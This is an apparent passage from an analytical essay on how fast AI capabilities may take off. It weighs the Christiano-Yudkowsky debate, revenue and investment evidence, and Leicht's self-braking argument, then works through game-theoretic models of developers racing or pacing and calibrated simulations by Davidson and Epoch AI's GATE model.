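Actual growth has exceeded that threshold. By Todd's figures, the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Revenue is not the same as output, and growth would probably slow as AI became a large part of the economy. Still, a world could fail Christiano's test without any of the leaps Yudkowsky expects.

Short timelines also make Christiano's test harder to pass. If output were to double within a single year starting in 2029, the four-year doubling would have had to begin in 2025, and world growth has shown no sign of it. Anyone who agrees with the AI Futures Project that AI may outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 must therefore expect either takeoff to fail the test or output to lag well behind capabilities.

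### What investment and revenue support

Events in 2025 and 2026 fit Christiano's premise about investment well. In 2021 he estimated spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to grow to hundreds of billions or more, largely in the hope of future profit. Anthropic alone now plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. Yudkowsky had called the largest investment Christiano described, trillions of dollars going into AI, "pretty darn prohibited" by his own model.

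Coding tools also developed in the order Christiano predicted. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with a large effect on programming well before the most powerful AI. But his revenue estimate was far too low. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have given less than about $250 million by early 2026. By then, Anthropic's coding agent alone had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion. Yudkowsky had declined to predict a path, and said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would much surprise him.

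Christiano later suggested a way to turn revenue into evidence. Suppose that someone who expects a sudden takeoff has no idea how big the AI industry will be when it happens, and spreads the probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. That range covers six factors of ten. When revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six are gone and the hypothesis has lost a third of its probability. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025 is 3.3 factors of ten above the bottom of the range:

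1 ÷ (1 − 3.3/6) ≈ 2.2

The evidence then favours a gradual takeoff by about 2.2 to 1, which would lower a one-in-three prior probability of a sudden takeoff to roughly 18 percent. At $100 billion the ratio would be 3 to 1. Greenblatt used investment instead of revenue and got a ratio of about 2 to 1.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, rejects the calculation. He thinks that today's language models will level off and that a different kind of AI will eventually replace them, so his view of takeoff implies nothing about how much language models will earn. This is a fair defence, but if language models become able to do most of the work in the economy, a later and better kind of AI will arrive in a world that has already changed, which is most of what Christiano predicted.

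Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on and settled on a bet about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance, while Christiano initially said less than 4 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. However, Christiano had allowed that a gold medal might come well before large economic effects. The result counts against his view of how fast AI would improve, but only weakly against his argument about profit, since hardly anyone was paying for Olympiad proofs.

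### Why a later jump remains possible

None of this evidence covers the stage at which AI does most AI research. Yudkowsky compares that stage to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny improvement in the design can raise the average number of further neutrons each neutron triggers from 0.999 to 1.001. That turns a reaction that would die out into one that grows without limit. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration will build up over time.

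Simple arithmetic shows that each of them has a point. Suppose that AI takes 12 months to double in capability, by whatever measure, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is less than 1, all the doublings that will ever happen fit into a finite period:

12 + 12k + 12k² + … = 12 ÷ (1 − k) months

In reality some physical limit would stop the process first, but the formula shows how the speed depends on k:

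| k | First three doublings | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 months | No end; each takes longer |
| 0.9 | 33 months | Complete after 120 months |
| 0.5 | 21 months | Complete after 24 months |

Yudkowsky is right that there is a threshold at k = 1. But worlds just above and just below it look much alike for the first few years, as Christiano would expect. Progress looks sudden only when k is well below 1 or when the first doubling is already very short. At k = 0.5, everything after the third doubling happens in three months, although the curve contains no jump.

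Whether doublings can become that short depends on what limits them. In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, Byrnes challenges the argument from profit. Its defenders can say that developers will already have used any one cheap and powerful ingredient, so something else must be holding progress back, but they cannot say this of every ingredient at once. Takeoff can be smooth only if at least one bottleneck is slow to remove.

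Limited compute is the most obvious constraint that could make takeoff gradual. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. The paper therefore focuses on explosions driven by software alone, and describes the evidence that they are possible as preliminary. Compute will make takeoff gradual if researchers need ever more chips to test each new idea, but not if they can keep finding large software improvements on the chips they already have.

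### Research or the wider economy

In a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave a different reason to expect a gradual takeoff. They argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, and comparatively little from automating research and development. Wages make up more than half of national income in the United States, while spending on research and development is about 3.5 percent of output. They also argued that researchers not only reason but also run equipment, manage projects and work with other people, so an AI able to replace them could already replace most other workers. The public would then see AI spread through many jobs before it transformed research.

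This argument is persuasive about the value to society, but a developer cares about the profit it can make from automating its own research, which may be much larger than its research budget suggests. Take a developer with a research budget of $20 billion and annual revenue of $40 billion, growing fourfold a year. If AI let it do the same research at half the cost, it would save $10 billion a year. If it instead used AI to release each new model six months earlier, its revenue would be twice as high at every date, because revenue that grows fourfold in a year doubles in six months. It would earn an extra $40 billion a year at first, and more later. The example assumes that better models drive the growth in revenue and that rivals do not speed up by as much.

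Most of that extra revenue would come from customers across the economy, where Erdil and Barnett expect the value to be. Automating research first would let the developer reach those customers faster. Its own research is also an unusually convenient place to start, because the developer needs no sales team or regulator's approval, already holds the relevant data, and employs people who can spot and fix the model's mistakes. AI research requires little equipment besides computers, so the point about physical tasks applies to it less than to biology or chemistry.

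The events of 2026 suggest that AI is changing AI research sooner than most other work. Even if AI contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR estimated, that difference in timing would be hard to reconcile with the view that broad automation must come first. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about takeoff if research soon ran short of compute or of real-world data, which only wider use of AI would supply.

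### Leicht's self-braking argument

Anton Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress* (2025), argues that very fast progress slows itself down. He borrows the term "homeostatic" from biology, where it describes how a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within limits. The faster AI advances and spreads, the more friction it creates inside companies, in the market for compute and in politics. Forecasters who get the technology right could therefore still predict dates that are too early.

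Leicht considers the organisational strain that comes from success the weakest of the three brakes. A developer with a popular product must hire people for reliability, marketing, legal work and management, and he thinks companies organised around products tend to lose their ability to innovate. On the *AI 2027* timeline, a company such as OpenAI would go from start-up to world-defining enterprise in under two years. Leicht doubts that smaller rivals could take over the research, because the leaders hold the contracts for scarce chips.

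So far there is little sign that rapid growth slows an AI company's research. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which should have strained the company, but METR found that its research had sped up. Growth may still have caused strain that AI's help more than offset. Large companies can also take many years to lose their edge, and a short takeoff would be over by then.

A limited supply of compute can slow AI development. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so decisions made in 2025 largely fixed the compute available in 2027. If AI becomes very useful in the meantime, customers will bid for that compute, and developers will have less for research. Cheaper models would help only partly. In Leicht's example, an AI agent that can work for twice as long and is used twice as much needs four times the compute, while prices fall perhaps threefold a year.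 He expects governments to face the same choice between using compute to run AI and using it for research, because an army would want to use a powerful system as well as improve it.

Serving customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in Anthropic's 2026 accounts, which do not yet show customers crowding out research. Customer demand may continue to slow research only slightly, for two reasons. First, better AI raises the value of compute in research as well as in customer service, so it is unclear whether developers will shift compute away from research. Second, research speed may respond only weakly to compute. In Gan's equation, speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a developer forced to cut research from half of its compute to a tenth would still work at 45 percent of its former speed.

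Of the forces that could slow AI, Leicht ties public backlash most closely to the speed of change. People can adapt to slow change, as they did when machines gradually replaced farm workers, but the automation of weaving came much faster and led to violent uprisings. He expects AI to provoke fear and resentment when it takes over work and relationships that people consider their own, and thinks politicians will see an advantage in responding, even during a race with China.

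Local election results in the US on November 3, 2026 gave this prediction some support. CNBC, as reported by Political Wire, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, most of which proposed restricting construction. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to the news organisation Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. But opponents mainly complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, whereas Leicht had stressed lost jobs and estrangement. The backlash came from people who live near the buildings, whether or not AI had affected their work.

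These votes would also act slowly. They restrict future construction in particular places, and developers can build elsewhere or pay more to win over a community. If opposition nonetheless spread so widely that compute doubled over a year instead of quadrupling, research would be about 29 percent slower at the end of that year by Gan's square-root rule. That would cause a noticeable delay over several years but would do little to stop a takeoff that used chips already in place. A law that limited AI research would have a much larger effect, and the local votes are only indirect evidence that such a law is coming.

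### The escape routes

Leicht concedes several ways in which AI progress could escape these brakes:

- AI could speed up AI research enough to outrun the friction.
- AI could help to remove the bottlenecks, for example by improving chip manufacturing or helping institutions to manage the disruption.
- Developers could stop releasing their best systems and concentrate on research, which would avoid much of the public reaction.
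- AI could spread directly to consumers, bypassing companies and professions that would otherwise slow it down.

He finds none of them likely. Consumers may bypass a graphic designer, but they will want a trusted institution behind decisions about money or health. Better chip factories and better government are possible but would take time. A developer that kept its systems to itself would struggle to raise money, because the sums required are growing so large that investors will demand proof of AI's effects in the real world. This last argument is strong for a company that needs new funding every year, but weaker for one that has already secured its compute and expects to finish within 18 months.

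Faster AI research is the most important way that takeoff could still be sudden. Leicht doubted this route in 2025 because many companies employed good engineers without making major advances, which suggested that engineering was not the main constraint. He also expected breakthroughs to keep depending on compute. He acknowledged that his argument may not persuade readers who expect an intelligence explosion driven by software.

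METR's estimate has weakened his first reason. If AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, then cheap and plentiful engineering was quite valuable after all, at least to a company that already had strong researchers and many chips. His point about compute still holds. If Tadepalli is right to suspect that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments, part of the acceleration used up a limited resource. Automating most research would also weaken some of the brakes more than others. An AI workforce would not suffer from a bloated management structure and could make better use of a fixed supply of chips, but it would not calm voters and might well alarm them.

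### Which premises concern incentives

Incentives support much of these arguments. They explain why someone will build a weaker AI if it is valuable, why a profitable field becomes crowded, why developers use AI in their own research, and why politicians respond to angry voters. Most of the evidence on these points from spending, revenue and elections has matched what Christiano and Leicht expected.

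Other premises concern technology. If most of an AI's usefulness comes from the last missing ingredient, profit cannot make a slightly worse AI useful. Profit also doesn't determine whether AI that can do research can do most other jobs, or how much software can improve without new chips. Investors can fund research into these questions, but they cannot choose the results. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, among others, therefore treats the returns to research as uncertain.

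Several claims about takeoff depend on both developers' incentives and how AI works. In a crowded field, it is less likely that everyone has missed a decisive idea, but how much any one idea can contribute depends on how AI works. Customers' demand for compute gives developers a reason to do less research, but how much this slows them depends on how much their research relies on compute. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every choice developers will make and still disagree about takeoff by years.

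## Game theory: when developers race and when they hold back

The best speed for one developer depends on how fast its rivals go. Economists began modeling this kind of problem around 1980, in work on firms competing for a patent. Later researchers added the possibility that the winner's technology harms everyone, then asked whether developers that can watch one another might slow down without a government forcing them to.

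### Patent races

In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to make a discovery wins a prize while the others get little or nothing. Early models disagreed about whether each firm spends more when it has more rivals. Glenn Loury found in 1979 that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed an assumption about costs and found the opposite.

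In Loury's model, a firm pays for its whole research programme at the start. An extra rival lowers the chance that this money earns a return, so the firm commits less. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm keeps paying until somebody wins. An extra rival makes an unfinished race less valuable, so each firm has more reason to try to win now and spends more. AI developers face both kinds of cost. They sign contracts for compute years ahead, but they can decide from month to month how much of it to use for research. The two models suggest that a new rival would make developers warier of signing long contracts but keener to put the compute they already have into research.

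In these models no firm can be ahead, because past research has no effect on the chance of success today. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), studied races in which experience accumulates. They assumed that two firms could not both expect a profit if they both stayed in to the end. Under that assumption, even a tiny head start decides the race if the follower can never overtake. Both firms can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever its rival does. The follower would have to give up at that point, so it may as well give up at the start.

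Competition lasts longer if the follower has some way to get ahead, such as a lucky breakthrough or progress that the leader cannot see. In one example, firms can advance by one or two steps at a time and learn of each other's progress one period late. Firms that are level near the finish compete at full effort, a firm one step behind may gamble on catching up, and a firm two steps behind gives up.

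Real followers are often less willing to give up. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. Celera started as the underdog but completed a draft of the genome in 2000. In Doraszelski's model, a firm puts in less effort as its knowledge grows, because that knowledge already gives it a good chance of success, so the follower works harder than the leader. A forecaster who sees one AI developer a few months ahead should not assume that the others will drop out.

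### Races with a shared disaster

A firm in a patent race can lose at most its investment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and an unsafe winner causes a disaster for everyone.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with neglecting safety, since a team that neglects safety can rarely beat a more capable one when μ is large.

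Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by δ. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. Each team is less likely to win, so it bears less of the risk that it creates by cutting corners.

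The researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

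Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different model. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

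UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation, which is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10, that a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and that the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent whoever wins. A firm that is sure to win expects

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

A firm that stays out and lets a rival win expects a payoff of −15. It therefore joins the race, although every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

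*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the stronger claim that players will race however large the shared catastrophe is. In the example, raising the damage from 100 to 1,000 would leave the advantage of winning at 8.5, because the expected damage is the same whether a firm wins or stays out. But this holds only if the firm's decision doesn't affect the risk. If staying out made the other firms hurry less, and so cut the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent, then with damage of 100 the firm would expect −5 from staying out and −6.5 from winning. Greater damage would widen that gap.

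The number of firms also affects what a limit on compute would do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have enough for both speed and safety. In that case, a limit on compute could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

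Competition can have the opposite effect on everyday harms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies firms that build products on another company's language model and pay for accidents such as toxic answers or bad advice. Competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. A firm gets no such advantage from preventing a catastrophe that would hit all firms equally.

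### Two developers that can watch each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once, but real developers can change speed when they see what their rivals are doing. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask when two profit-seeking developers would hold back without such an agreement.

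The model in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, has two developers, each of which chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it gains one unit in a year at full speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no risk while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, both developers face a hazard, which may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both developers' profits for good. Until then, each earns profit at the rate

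profit = exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a developer's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both profits grow when the two advance together. Development has no direct cost, and the developers care only about profit. If they also cared about harm to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain.

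The simplest case has a constant hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose that the developers start level with each other and with the threshold, and that they discount future profits at a rate r. If both pace, they advance at speed g and never face any risk. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), which makes the future worth

1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

times current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future just as a higher discount rate would:

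1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing together is worth more than racing when λ, the annual hazard of losing everything, is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04 a year, racing adds two percentage points to annual profit growth, which is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything is below about 2 percent a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a λ of 3 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit and racing 11.1.

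A joint gain from pacing does not mean that either developer will pace. Suppose that both had to choose a speed once and for all. To find what a developer would earn against a rival that chose differently, one needs α and β separately, so take 0.10 and 0.06. The developer's payoffs, in years of current profit, are then:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 12.5 | 7.1 |
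| Developer races | 16.7 | 11.1 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff from racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 11.1 instead of the 12.5 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses to set out the case for racing before arguing against it.

The dilemma changes if the developers can see and respond to each other's moves. If its rival would start racing at the same moment, a developer that races earns 11.1 instead of 16.7. Continuing to pace earns it 12.5, so it paces.

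### Three ranges of hazard

Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. Above the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), developers get a higher payoff from pacing together than from racing together. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. In the example, the cutoffs are 2 and 5 percent a year.

Below 2 percent, racing is an equilibrium but lasting pacing is not. A developer that always races gets at least the payoff from joint racing, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed and so can neither overtake it nor raise the risk beyond the level of joint racing. When joint racing is worth more than pacing, each developer would therefore abandon pacing.

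Between 2 and 5 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing is the better choice if each developer expects the other to keep pacing as long as it does too. But if a developer expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down achieves little. When the two are level, the rival's AI would cross the threshold anyway, and the developer would face the same hazard with lower profits.

A developer with a lead has more control over the risk, because it alone determines how far the best AI is above the threshold. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and holds its speed at g for a short time before racing again. It avoids the hazard λ for that time but gives up progress worth (1 − g)α, so it would slow down alone only if λ were greater than (1 − g)α. When both developers slow down, each also benefits from the other's lost progress, which is worth (1 − g)β, so the cutoff for slowing down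 together is lower by exactly that amount.

Above 5 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. "Only pacing" means that pacing is the only one of these two strategies that is an equilibrium, but the comparison leaves out other strategies. In part of the middle range, for example, sufficiently patient developers could take turns advancing and both earn more than by pacing.

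Developers that follow the pacing strategy still race in some situations. They race while they are below the threshold, and a follower races to catch up while the leader may wait for it. They also race if they are too far above the threshold, because during a pause the hazard continues and their profits stop growing. With a hazard of 3 percent in the example, the limit is about 1.3 years of full-speed progress above the threshold, a gap that safety work would need 2.6 years to close. In a takeoff, developers could pass such a limit quickly and would then no longer see a pause as in their joint interest.

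Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because it lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 3 percent. Developers would have less to gain from racing because pacing would be nearly as fast. A higher hazard also favours pacing, contrary to what Tan's argument would suggest, because each developer's restraint can now affect what the other does.

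The 4 percent growth rate may make restraint look easier than it is. Frontier companies' revenue has been growing several-fold a year. If racing together made profits grow fourfold a year, α − β would be about 1.39 and the lower cutoff would be 0.69, or a 50 percent chance of disaster each year. At any smaller hazard, the developers would race. But the model requires the discount rate to exceed α − β, so at ordinary discount rates it cannot describe indefinite growth this fast. It fits a long period of steady growth better than an 18-month takeoff, and the 2 percent figure is only an illustration.

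### Hidden progress

Developers often have models that their rivals have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The capability affects profits or risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only after the lag. A developer that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

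Pacing can survive a short lag but not a long one. With a constant hazard and the numbers used above, the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |

In every row, developers get a higher payoff from pacing together than from racing together, but beyond the stated lag each would gain by breaking away. Racing is an equilibrium at any lag. The limits are long because the example uses low annual rates. If all of those rates, including growth, discounting and the hazard, were ten times higher, the limits would be ten times shorter, and the longest would be just under six months.

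Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic was a step in this direction, although Anthropic's redactions limited what rivals could learn from it. To reassure its rivals, a developer may have to reveal how fast it is progressing without revealing how they could progress equally fast. An evaluator could publish a measure of speed and keep the developer's methods secret, though rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

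### When information about rivals is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that, under intense rivalry, the danger can rise when teams know one another's capabilities. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the danger rises from 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when both know both. Fudenberg and Koh's model deals with a different kind of information, so this result does not necessarily contradict its case for openness.

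In Armstrong's model, teams learn about abilities that are fixed, and they choose their safety only once, so they can't use the information to check on a rival or respond to its actions. They learn only how close the race is. The leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.8 allows 80 percent safety, while a lead of 0.2 allows only 20 percent, so information makes close races more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers learn what their rivals have been doing and can still respond, which removes most of the benefit of racing ahead in secret.

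Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) instead assumes that a higher score only makes winning more likely. In this model, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, public information often makes the race safer, because competitors that discover a wide gap between them compete less. Luck and unexpected discoveries play a large part in AI research, which suggests that public information would often make an AI race safer, unless developers believe that a lead of a few weeks during takeoff would decide the outcome.

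Information about a rival's conduct can be harmful too. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, a developer that stops can never restart, and it fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Each would therefore like the other to stop first. Faster detection reduces what a developer loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may wait. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and then restore it once detection is fast enough. The problem probably depends on stopping being permanent, because a developer that could resume at any time would risk less by slowing down first.

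### What payoffs cannot predict

At a hazard of 3 percent in the example, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so a forecaster who knew α, β, g, the discount rate and the hazard exactly still would not know which the developers would choose. A milestone two units of capability away would arrive after two years if they raced and after four if they paced. Each developer would do better if both paced, but neither can safely pace without expecting the other to do the same.

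The forecaster therefore has to estimate what the developers expect of each other. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is either cooperative, meaning it will pace until it sees somebody racing, or will race whatever happens. The developer can race from the start, or it can pace and switch if it finds that the rival is racing. If each sees the other's progress a year late, pacing first is better only if the developer thinks there is at least a 33 percent chance that its rival is cooperative. With a one-month lag, a 3 percent chance is enough. Quicker monitoring thus makes cooperation worth trying even between developers that hardly trust each other.

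In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on how much developers trust their rivals to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever.

Public statements can affect the outcome in the middle range without changing anyone's payoffs. When leading AI executives called for pacing in September 2026, they may have made rivals more willing to slow down, if the rivals believed them. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can lead its competitors to slow down. But where racing is the only equilibrium, a promise to pace is worth little unless someone can enforce it. Forecasts may also affect the outcome, because a developer that reads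 a confident prediction of an all-out race has more reason to start racing.

### Unknown payoffs, divided companies and different prizes

These models need payoffs that nobody can measure. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs in its tables, not the numbers. The order is not enough to answer many questions. Raising the hazard from 2.1 to 3 percent leaves the order of the payoffs in the one-off choice unchanged, but it extends the longest lag at which pacing is sustainable from five months to nearly five years.

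Sources disagree even on the order of the payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, describes a game between the United States and China in which cooperation has the highest payoff but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk of doom. Gan's simulations avoid the problem by fitting the strength of competition to an assumed speed.

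Developers also act on their own estimates of the hazard, which may differ. Suppose one developer thinks it is 1 percent a year and the other thinks it is 3 percent. The optimist values racing at 14.3 and pacing at 12.5, so it races. The pessimist then races too, because it would get 11.1 from racing and only 7.1 from pacing alone. The more optimistic developer therefore determines the outcome, even if the pessimist is right. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows where the safety threshold is, but a developer that overestimated the threshold could cross it without meaning to take any risk.

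Another objection is that a company is not a single decision-maker. Anthropic's founders share power with a trust, for instance, and employees have their own views. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement on pacing that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made while those companies were still competing to build stronger models. If enough researchers refused to work on a dangerous project or left, racing would become slower and more expensive, which a model could represent as a change in payoffs.

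A company is harder to model when its policy depends on which internal group prevails. Pacing in the middle range relies on each developer expecting the other to match it, whether it goes slowly or races. A new chief executive could start racing even though the rival was going slowly, and a cautious board could refuse to race after the rival had started. Rivals would have to judge the balance of power inside the company as well as its profits.

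The developers may also want different things. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise describes the dangers of a race in which all parties place enormous value on reaching superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* questions that premise, because the winner might gain no decisive advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lack of a decisive advantage would mean lower enmity (e). If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ is 1, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

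In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers that served separate markets would have a low β. If a rival's progress did not reduce a developer's profits, β would be zero and the two cutoffs would coincide, so the range with both equilibria would disappear. The developers would still race at a low hazard, because each would profit from its own progress. A forecaster could roughly estimate β from sales. The larger the share of a developer's customers who leave when a rival releases a better model, the higher β is.

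## Calibrated simulations in which speed is a choice

Economists who simulate AI development have to put a number on every payoff, including those nobody can measure. But they get answers in months and dollars, and they can see which assumptions those answers depend on. Three such simulations differ mainly in who sets the pace of development. Investors set it in Tom Davidson's, spending more as AI becomes more useful. A planner who acts for the whole world sets it in the GATE model, and three competing developers set it in Li Gan's.

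### Spending that follows usefulness

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. He measured progress by the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

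His best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

Spending in the model depends on how useful AI has become. When AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Total spending on chips doubles about every three years, and resources for hardware research grow by 17 percent a year instead of about 4. AI also does part of the work in research and the wider economy, which speeds up progress and produces income for larger training runs.

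Davidson first estimated a takeoff of 8 years, using a rough calculation with rising human investment but no help from AI. A more careful version with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years. Letting AI automate research and other work cut this to 5 years, a reduction by a factor of about 2.5. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median was about 3 years, with 10% of runs taking less than 0.8 years and 10% taking more than 12.5.

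The rough calculation also shows how much one spending decision can shorten takeoff. If developers don't put a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run, effective compute grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so a takeoff that requires a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. If they do, and gain one of the four tenfold increases that way, takeoff lasts seven and a half years. If takeoff needed only a hundredfold increase, the same decision would cut it from five years to two and a half.

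Davidson based these spending decisions on historical data rather than anyone's incentives. He estimated how fast investment would grow by looking at past semiconductor sales, the expansion of munitions production in wartime, and US research on defence and space after the Second World War. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he suggests that a developer might prefer improving its best AI to selling it if it expected to automate its own research, but his model includes no rival companies and no developer who could make that choice.

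Investors also seem to have moved earlier than Davidson's threshold implies. He equates 6 percent of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year, far more than AI companies earn, yet Anthropic alone plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. The comparison is imperfect because the threshold concerns what AI could readily do, not what customers already pay for. Still, developers raised the money on expectations, well before AI had economic effects of that size.

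### A planner who would spend $25 trillion

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, replaces the wake-up rule with a planner's decision. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. Each year a benevolent planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximise the present value of all future consumption. The planner cannot build everything at once, because rapid expansion is expensive in the model. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how companies in the AI market would compete.

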